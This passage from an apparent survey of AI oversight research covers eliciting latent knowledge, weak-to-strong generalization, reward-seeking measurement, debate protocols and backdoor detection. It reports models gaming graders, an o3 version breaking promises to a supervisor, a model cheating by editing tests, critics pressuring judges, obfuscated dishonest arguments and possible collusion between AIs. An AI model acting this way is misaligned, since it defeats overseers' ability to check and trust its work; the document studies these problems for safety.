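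With these sequences, the diamond looks safe about half the time, and when it does, a person would consider a real rescue and tampering equally likely. The simulator matches that judgment, so across all these sequences it gives each a probability of about 25 percent on average. It almost never reports both together, although two independent events that common would coincide 6 percent of the time. The translator reports tampering 49 percent of the time and a rescue 1 percent of the time, with about as much overlap as chance would produce. Penalizing the simulator's negative correlation would therefore favor the translator.

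But a reporter could learn to pass this check too, by adjusting its answers to remove the correlation. This requires identifying where people's expectations are wrong, which could mean running the whole predictor many times. The breaker replies that a much smaller model may be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times as large as the human model, a reporter could use a model only twice as large as the human one, which would take negligible compute compared with direct translation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from watertight and think that some consistency check might still give honesty a large computational advantage.

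In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples listed so far, but the organizers found new counterexamples to the winning proposals too.

One winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change only gradually when the world changes gradually. In an imagined series of thefts, a screen with a false picture goes up in front of the camera, twice as fast each time. At the tenth theft, it goes up between two frames, so no human viewer could notice. The simulator's answer suddenly switches from "gone" to "safe", while the translator keeps answering "gone". The proposal fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes what is stored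 but reverses its meaning, so the translator's answers would jump as well.

Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when another AI could use its answers, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could encode that information in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Other entrants proposed identifying a simulator by how easily one could turn it into a general predictor of human behavior. The organizers replied that a simulator could exist in a scrambled form that performs its task but is too hard to adapt to any other. Cryptographers think it plausible that programs in general can be scrambled this way. However, this counterexample relies on computational hardness to hide what the simulator is, while the original problem doesn't depend on hardness. Ordinary training also seems unlikely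 to produce a scrambled program.

### Looking inside the model

Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could base feedback on a model's internal states. This could distinguish two agents that behave identically in training. If a single neuron showed whether the diamond was in the room, people could look at that neuron. They would have to check that the neuron didn't instead show whether a person would think the diamond was there, but they might be able to tell from its connections to other neurons.

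Christiano and colleagues expect the hard cases to be those where a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated combination of internal states. With a flexible enough interpretation, researchers could then find the structure they are looking for even if it isn't there. To choose among several interpretations that fit the known cases, they would need consistency checks and a preference for some kinds of interpretation over others, but the breaker has already attacked both of these tools. Internal states provide more evidence than answers alone, but researchers still need a way to tell which interpretation is right.

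*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a different kind of AI system, with one syntax for facts and another for things that people say. A user can therefore ask how probable it is that the diamond is gone, separately from how probable it is that someone would say so. Training also penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. This design doesn't by itself guarantee that the system uses the factual syntax for what is true rather than for what careful people would conclude. By the proposal's own account, a system's internal states could also contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

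In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. The 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues offers no solution.

### Whether models have beliefs to report

The definition of an honest answer assumes that the agent has a single set of probabilities about the world. Richens and Everitt's theorem supports this assumption for robustly capable agents, but no real model performs optimally after every possible change. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it an open question whether language models have anything that deserves to be called a belief.

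They reject the common argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for knowing the truth, but people still keep track of many truths because it is useful. A model might do the same in order to predict text well. Researchers can't test this as they would with people, by offering bets, because a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth that meets four requirements, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

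- Accuracy: it is mostly right about questions on which the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

Accuracy raises the problem of the two reporters again, because researchers can measure it only on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners" and with "accepted by scientists". Coherence doesn't rule out these alternatives either, since a false but consistent picture of the world would also pass. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published method for reading truth from a model's internal states. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they added sentences containing "not", so the method hadn't found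 a general representation of truth.

Some evidence also counts against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases in which a model seemed to represent truth differently for statements about cities and for their negations. If a model represents truth only in this piecemeal way, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has no single belief-like representation. An instruction to "report what you believe" might then have no clear meaning across all subjects.

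These doubts weaken the general definition of honesty more than they weaken the vault example. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge either, and they count a reporter as dishonest only in flagrant cases. In the vault example, the predictor correctly forecasts the video because its calculations account for the fake picture, yet the reporter reports that the diamond is still there. Whether or not the predictor has beliefs in a philosopher's sense, it contains the information the owner needs.

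## Learning the truth from flawed labels

Friedl and colleagues proved that a model fitting flawed labels as well as possible also copies the mistakes it can predict. A model with a looser fit might still learn the truth. The number of errors matters less than whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 programs as working or faulty, and 2,000 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, every program has the same 20 percent chance of a wrong label, so about 80 percent of the labels for any kind of program are right. Among 25 programs of the same kind, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is about 1 in 2,700.

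If each label has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the true rule disagrees with about 20 percent of the labels. A rule that is wrong about 10 percent of programs disagrees with about 26 percent, because it conflicts with most of the labels on those programs. With enough labels, the true rule fits best. Finding it may still take too much computation, as with noisy parity.

Now suppose that all 2,000 errors are approvals of programs that mishandle dates, a fault the engineer never notices. The rule "approve programs that work" disagrees with 2,000 labels, while the rule "approve programs that work or that only mishandle dates" disagrees with none. With ten times as many labels from the same engineer, the true rule would disagree with 20,000 and the other rule still with none.

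The reduction in log loss shows how much a predictor gains by learning the errors. A predictor that always gives the true answer a probability of 80 percent loses an average of 0.72 bits per label, whether the errors are random or all concern dates. No predictor can do better on new labels if the errors are random, but if they all concern dates, one that has learned what the engineer misses can reduce its loss to zero.

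Many real errors fall between these extremes. Suppose a third of all programs have the date fault. If the engineer misses it 40 percent of the time, most labels on programs with the fault are still right, and a model that always gives the more common label will be more accurate than the engineer. If the engineer misses it 60 percent of the time, the same model will be wrong about every program with the fault. It will then be wrong about 33 percent of all programs, compared with 20 percent for the engineer's labels.

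### The easier of two patterns

Training doesn't always produce the rule that fits best, because some rules are easier for a network to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which an easy feature and a harder one both predicted the label. In one, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label.

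Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Replacing the vehicles with random ones didn't change their answers, but replacing the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. One of the networks classified the vehicles with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on them alone, so the vehicles weren't too hard to learn.

The networks sometimes relied on a simple feature even when more complex ones were more accurate. In another dataset, one simple feature could predict 95 percent of the labels, and several more complex features could each predict all of them. The networks relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent.

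Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The first number in each input is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other. Either number alone determines the class, but the trained network relies almost entirely on the first. A likely reason is that the second number's positive and negative values cancel out when its product with the label is averaged over the data, so early gradients mostly strengthen the network's reliance on the first. Once the network uses the first number to give confident, correct answers, the loss is close to zero and little gradient remains for learning from the second.

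This preference can help or hurt a model that learns from flawed labels. If recognizing a working program is easier than predicting what the engineer will miss, the model may learn the true rule even though that rule fits only 80 percent of the labels. If predicting what will satisfy the engineer is easier, the model may learn to do that instead, even when all the labels are right.

### Features that a network learns but neglects

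A network that relies on the easier feature may still have learned the harder one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied networks that classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In the standard training set, 95 percent of the birds appear against a matching background of water or land, so a network can do well by using the background.

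The researchers also trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. On new images, its accuracy was only 38.4 percent for the hardest combination of bird and background. But when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, its accuracy was 94 percent for the harder type of bird, nearly as high as that of a network trained on balanced data. The network had learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

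To change these weights, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network and replaced its last layer. They trained the new layer on a small set of correctly labeled images in which the background said nothing about the bird. The same method worked on three other tasks:

| Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy on the worst group before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
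| Hair color | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | Words such as "no" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell on all four tasks, for example from 98.1 to 94.2 percent for birds, because the misleading clue had helped with ordinary cases.

The networks in the table had already trained on other images or text, and may have learned the useful features there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, on images like those of Shah and colleagues. Networks that were always wrong when the two halves conflicted often still represented the harder half well enough for a new last layer to use it. The main exception was images that combined digits and vehicles, when the two had always matched in training. If they conflicted in just 1 percent of the training images,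 a new last layer could recover the vehicle too.

In the engineer's example, this suggests that a few correct labels on programs with date faults could be enough to correct a model that already represents those faults. But someone has to know which cases to collect and how to label them. Researchers have also tried to elicit such knowledge without labels, which raises separate problems.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

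Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a capable model could learn from a weaker one without copying its mistakes. The weaker model stood in for people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. The researchers used models related to GPT-4, then the company's best model. The largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

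They first fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. The share of the performance gap recovered is

(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor),

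where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the copy 90, the student has recovered half of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of an added method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest difference in model size |
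| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size raised it |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without labels, added about 10 to 20 points |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that the students had already learned much of what they needed in pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to perform. The confidence method rewards a student for giving confident answers even when they differ from the supervisor's. On language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

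Students still copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

As in the bird experiments, flawed labels could leave a model with better knowledge than its answers showed. On a selection of language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the original model was right 72 percent of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of probe was right 78 percent of the time. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent.

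Burns and colleagues note that their experiments may be too easy because the students had learned from human writing, and so may already have seen people perform these tasks well. Future systems may have knowledge that no human text contains. An image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student had learned from unlabeled images. When that student trained on labels from a supervisor with 56.6 percent accuracy, it reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when it trained on correct labels.

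Second, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, but these students had little practice predicting what a smaller model would say, so imitating the supervisor may have been unusually hard.

### When students copy mistakes

To test the second concern, Burns and colleagues compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. The students were simple classifiers that used the internal features of a language model. When the supervisor used only some of these features, the student could imitate it exactly and hardly improved on it. When the researchers instead randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as that supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor's systematic ones, the student removed the random errors but was only about as accurate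 as the original supervisor.

They then made the supervisor trivial for language models to imitate by adding its opinion to every question, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Ordinary fine-tuning recovered 0.2 percent of the gap, compared with about 20 percent without the added opinion. With the confidence method, recovery fell from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent. This is an extreme case, but it suggests that the high figures in the main experiments depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict.

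Later theory explains how a student can improve on its supervisor. Suppose a student can represent the truth but not all of its supervisor's errors. If it fits the supervisor's answers as closely as it can, it keeps only the errors it can represent. In the simplest case, the student's average squared error equals the supervisor's minus the average squared difference between their answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a more general inequality with a correction term that can cancel the improvement.

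Disagreement is therefore a good sign only under certain conditions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with three coin tosses, u, z and v, each worth 1 or −1. A supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so it learns to predict 2u + z.

- If the true value is ½u + v, the supervisor was right to include v. The student's average squared error is 4.25, compared with 3.25 for the supervisor.
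- If the true value is −½u − v, the supervisor had the wrong sign for v. The student's error is 8.25, compared with 11.25 for the supervisor.

The inputs and both sets of predictions are identical in the two cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can show whether the student is better than its supervisor, but correct labels can. Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed to decide how much to trust each of several supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has. Their theorems cover linear learners, so they don't directly apply to fine-tuning a whole language model.

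A student that can represent the errors in its labels may still avoid learning them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, in which the student trains under stronger restrictions or stops training before it has absorbed the errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) mentions a theory based on data that contain both easy and hard patterns. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training too long on weak labels and finds that the supervisor's confidence needs to match its accuracy.

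The student's improvement over the teacher can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed. For one kind of target, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

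### Whether a model follows its grader or its users

When reinforcement learning uses an automated grader's scores as rewards, a model might learn to do what users want or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was following the grader or trying to please users by changing what it believed each prefers. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents claimed that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is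 following the grader. The documents covered users' preferences as well because a model that wants to please users might otherwise assume that users share the grader's preference.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that model.

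They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Their choices among the other three changed much less, which counts against the idea that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

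In another experiment, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two goals.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
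|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often when it believed that the grader rewarded completion as it had before it saw any of the documents. It mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but not when it believed that only the leadership wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference in a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

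Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. In one coding evaluation, changing the documents shifted the original model's choices toward the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift increased only from 2 to 15 points.

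This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants, but it doesn't show why. The o3 run may have favored this strategy because it was easy to learn, or because its graders sometimes rewarded behavior that users wouldn't want. The trend also comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, and more capable models might realize that someone had altered their beliefs.

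### Telling the model how its feedback is flawed

If developers can't correct the feedback, they could describe its flaws to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they described a better evaluator than any the model had encountered, hoping it would behave as that evaluator would want.

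In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted answers. Each prompt described the evaluator's perspective as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative. They then tested the model with a description of an unbiased evaluator. An AI judge rated it even-handed on 64.8 percent of paired questions from opposite political sides, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without descriptions and 49.4 percent for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The original Llama scored 82.0 percent, so the descriptions prevented slightly less than half of the drop caused by slanted training. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the scores.

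In the second experiment, a model checked a user's answers to one-digit sums. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for approving it. The value of s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated it as the evaluator's "suggestibility". When the model was tested with suggestibility set to zero, its rate of wrongly agreeing was 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without such descriptions. Its accuracy was 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs. The method worked in six of nine runs and failed in three.

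This was easier than learning with no useful feedback. Because s averaged 1, approving wrong answers earned as much reward on average as rejecting them, so training a model without descriptions did not favor honesty on those questions. But s was below 1 in about half of the training cases, and the descriptions identified those cases. A model with descriptions was therefore trained on many examples in which honesty earned more reward, and only had to extend the pattern to a stricter evaluator.

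Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give little weight to a description of an ideal evaluator if no such evaluator has ever graded it. They also expect descriptions to contain errors, but argue that describing how feedback works is easier than giving perfect feedback. That seems right for flaws people know about, such as a tendency to accept flattery. But an engineer who doesn't know that she misses date faults can't mention them in the prompt. She could only write that she sometimes makes mistakes, and the model would have to work out which of her labels were wrong.

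## Correct answers that an overseer cannot check

In the vault example, the predicted video looked the same whether or not the thief had taken the diamond. Suppose instead that the overseer, meaning whoever grades the AI, sees enough to settle the question but can't do the computation that would settle it. The worry then rests on three premises:

1. What the overseer sees determines whether an outcome is harmful.
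2. The AI can compute the answer.
3. Under a stated hardness assumption, neither the overseer nor any efficient learner trained on data the overseer can produce does noticeably better than guessing.

If all three hold, the overseer also can't check a bare "harmful" or "harmless" from the AI. Anyone who could check such answers could also produce them by guessing, checking the guess and switching if it failed. The overseer's grades would therefore carry almost no usable information about the truth, and collecting more of them or training a second model on them wouldn't help.

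These premises don't imply that the AI will lie or that it can't prove its answer. They also don't rule out the overseer learning the outcome later or examining the AI's internal states.

The second and third premises are also hard to satisfy together. If developers trained the AI efficiently on data the overseer could have produced, the training itself is an efficient learning method of the kind the third premise rules out. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) uses similar reasoning about hidden behavior that someone installs through training data. If an efficient procedure can prepare the data from labeled examples, then preparing the data and training on it is an efficient way to learn that behavior. The AI's advantage must therefore come from somewhere else, such as private data, far more computation, or having set the problem itself. Anyone who multiplies two large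 primes knows the factors of a number that nobody else can factor, and someone who writes a program may know what it does without being unusually good at analyzing programs.

### Answers that come with a proof

Suppose an outcome is harmful if the smaller of a 600-digit number's two prime factors ends in 3. If an AI is asked whether the outcome is harmful, the overseer can't check a bare "yes" or "no", but can check the two factors by multiplying them and running a fast test that each is prime. Since the number has only one prime factorization, the factors prove either answer. Developers can encourage the AI to supply them by rewarding only answers that come with valid factors.

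The same is true of many patterns that no efficient learner can find. An AI that knew the 128-bit key of a pseudorandom function could give it to the overseer, who could test it on the 9,333 labeled examples that Valiant's theorem calls for. For the noisy 500-bit parity, the overseer would only have to count how many of the 2,000 labels the proposed rule got wrong. Computational hardness alone therefore doesn't prevent a cooperative AI from explaining a pattern in a way the overseer can check.

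Other questions have a short proof for only one of their possible answers. For example, an input that makes a program delete its user's files proves that the program is harmful, but there is generally no equally short proof that no such input exists.

### What questioning adds

When there is no short proof, the overseer may still be able to test an answer by asking questions. Suppose a color-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If the balls were the same color, the friend would be right half the time, and would give 20 correct answers in a row less than once in a million attempts.

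This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover whose power may be unlimited. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. Later work, which Adi Shamir completed, showed that an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

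The prover may need an enormous amount of computation, though. The method also converts the question into algebra, which doesn't work in general if answering the question requires consulting a black box, such as a person's judgment.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI challenge the first. The two AIs give answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each AI for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

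For example, suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She counts 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, and Bob replies that the second count is wrong. Alice must then split the range from 51 to 100 and give a count for each half, and Bob again points to the false one. After at most seven splits, Alice is making a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 13. For a count of the primes among all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 100 rounds replace roughly 10³⁰ checks.

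Irving and colleagues proved that debate with an efficient judge can settle any question in PSPACE, given perfect play and polynomially many rounds. They also had AIs debate which digit a handwritten image showed, with a classifier that saw only six pixels as the judge. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because Bob has to know the correct number of primes in every range. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own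 computation is short.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can win without knowing where its own argument goes wrong. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems about 50 percent likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is wrong (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but neither debater knows which.

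The dishonest debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the false one about 2 percent of the time. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

A judge who rejected every argument of this kind would also reject honest ones. A correct argument may have just as many steps, all necessary, and a dishonest opponent can claim that one of them is wrong without saying which. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument whose steps nearly always pass inspection. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it in physics debates between people, and as far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every question they studied.

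According to one analysis of debate, if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that they could prove in writing to an efficient checker, which may make random choices. Debate would then add little to ordinary short proofs. This matters because experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer, perhaps from experience with many similar cases, but cannot write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

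### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the task so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

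The final subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns a reward if Bob's next probabilities, or the person's verdict, show that his previous estimate was wrong in the direction she named. She loses the same amount if it was wrong in the other direction.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains nothing. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she could gain from Bob's uncertainty only if she knew where the flaw was.

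Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities with limited extra computation. They do this by repeatedly playing Alice against herself and adjusting Bob's probabilities whenever she can detect an error, until she can no longer tell the probabilities from the truth.

An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any small set of subclaims. Suppose someone changes the answers to the subclaims at random, so that each changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε.

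For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority requires reversing a quarter of the supporting studies. Someone who reverses a random quarter changes each supporting study with probability ¼ and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, reversing any one of the 50 is enough, so ρ is 50. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000.

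If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, then her average reward in a debate with d levels of subclaims is at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. For any strategy she might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward over many questions to

P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob uses enough computation. She therefore does best by answering almost all questions correctly.

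The rewards shrink quickly as the debate gets deeper. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096, so η has to be much smaller than that. The bound on Bob's computation grows in proportion to 1/η². It also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The theorem treats q as fixed, but anyone running the protocol would have to supply that much computation or find a way for Bob to use less.

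The protocol rejects a true claim if it has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss of usefulness because the protocol can't distinguish true from false claims that rest on unstable arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected the error.

### Which arguments remain out of reach

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) leave open whether most questions have stable arguments. In a reply to their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because it excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate. She also doubted that everything a model knows has a compact and stable argument, and cited translation learned without supervision as one counterexample.

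The guarantee also requires Bob to have access to everything Alice knows how to do. Irving confirmed in the same discussion that a stronger or very different Alice could use arguments that Bob cannot defend against. If Alice's advantage is a secret she chose herself, Bob needs that secret too. A judge's systematic errors are also a problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

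In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice has to say which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, which makes her lose, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but fewer than half do. She is then wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so picking one of them at random catches her at least a quarter of the time.

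With five levels of such claims, Bob reaches a false statement at the bottom level in at least one debate in 1,024. About 4,700 repetitions would catch Alice with 99 percent probability, whereas checking everything would take about 9.5 billion (99⁵) judgments. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one covers each question instead of an average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

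Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim, even when the claim is divided in the best available way. For a proof in which every step matters, that is no better than checking every step. A better protocol for such arguments would have to use some knowledge of how human judgments relate to each other.

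It is also unclear how much the second AI adds in principle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that, in a black-box model, an argument from a single prover can replace a debate with an efficient honest opponent and keep the same guarantees. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses one AI and restores it to a saved state before each question, so it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. Its experiments are only a proof of concept. They use simple majority votes, which the overseer could have estimated by sampling without any AI.

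### Debate in training

Experiments have mostly tested simpler forms of debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. When the same model also acted as a critic and argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

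The critic also tried to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the same experiments describes critiques in bold and capital letters that demanded a verdict against the solution. When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate. Training was stable with limits of up to 150 words, but these might leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate is informative only if both AIs are trying to win, since two misaligned AIs could collude.

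In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate beat having a single AI argue its case only when the judge was above a certain level of capability (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*).

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, the prover's average reward remained near or below zero, and subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and what models learn through gradient-based training. They list small models and shallow debates among the likely contributing causes, but argue that the experiment's small scale doesn't fully explain the failure. They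 didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their result mainly shows that training can fail to find a good strategy even when one exists.

### Learning a rule and detecting rare behavior

An overseer may also need to know whether a model that behaves well on almost every input behaves differently on a few. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game. An attacker chooses a rule from a known class and then receives a random input, called the trigger. The attacker produces a second rule from the same class, which must disagree with the first on the trigger but can disagree on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. A defender receives either the first rule with an ordinary input or the second rule with the trigger, and must tell which.

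If an efficient learner exists for the class, an efficient defender provably exists too, provided ε is small enough. The defender collects the rule's answers on ordinary inputs, keeping the sample small enough that it probably contains no altered cases. It then learns a new rule from the sample and checks whether the two rules agree on the suspicious input. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the test reliable.

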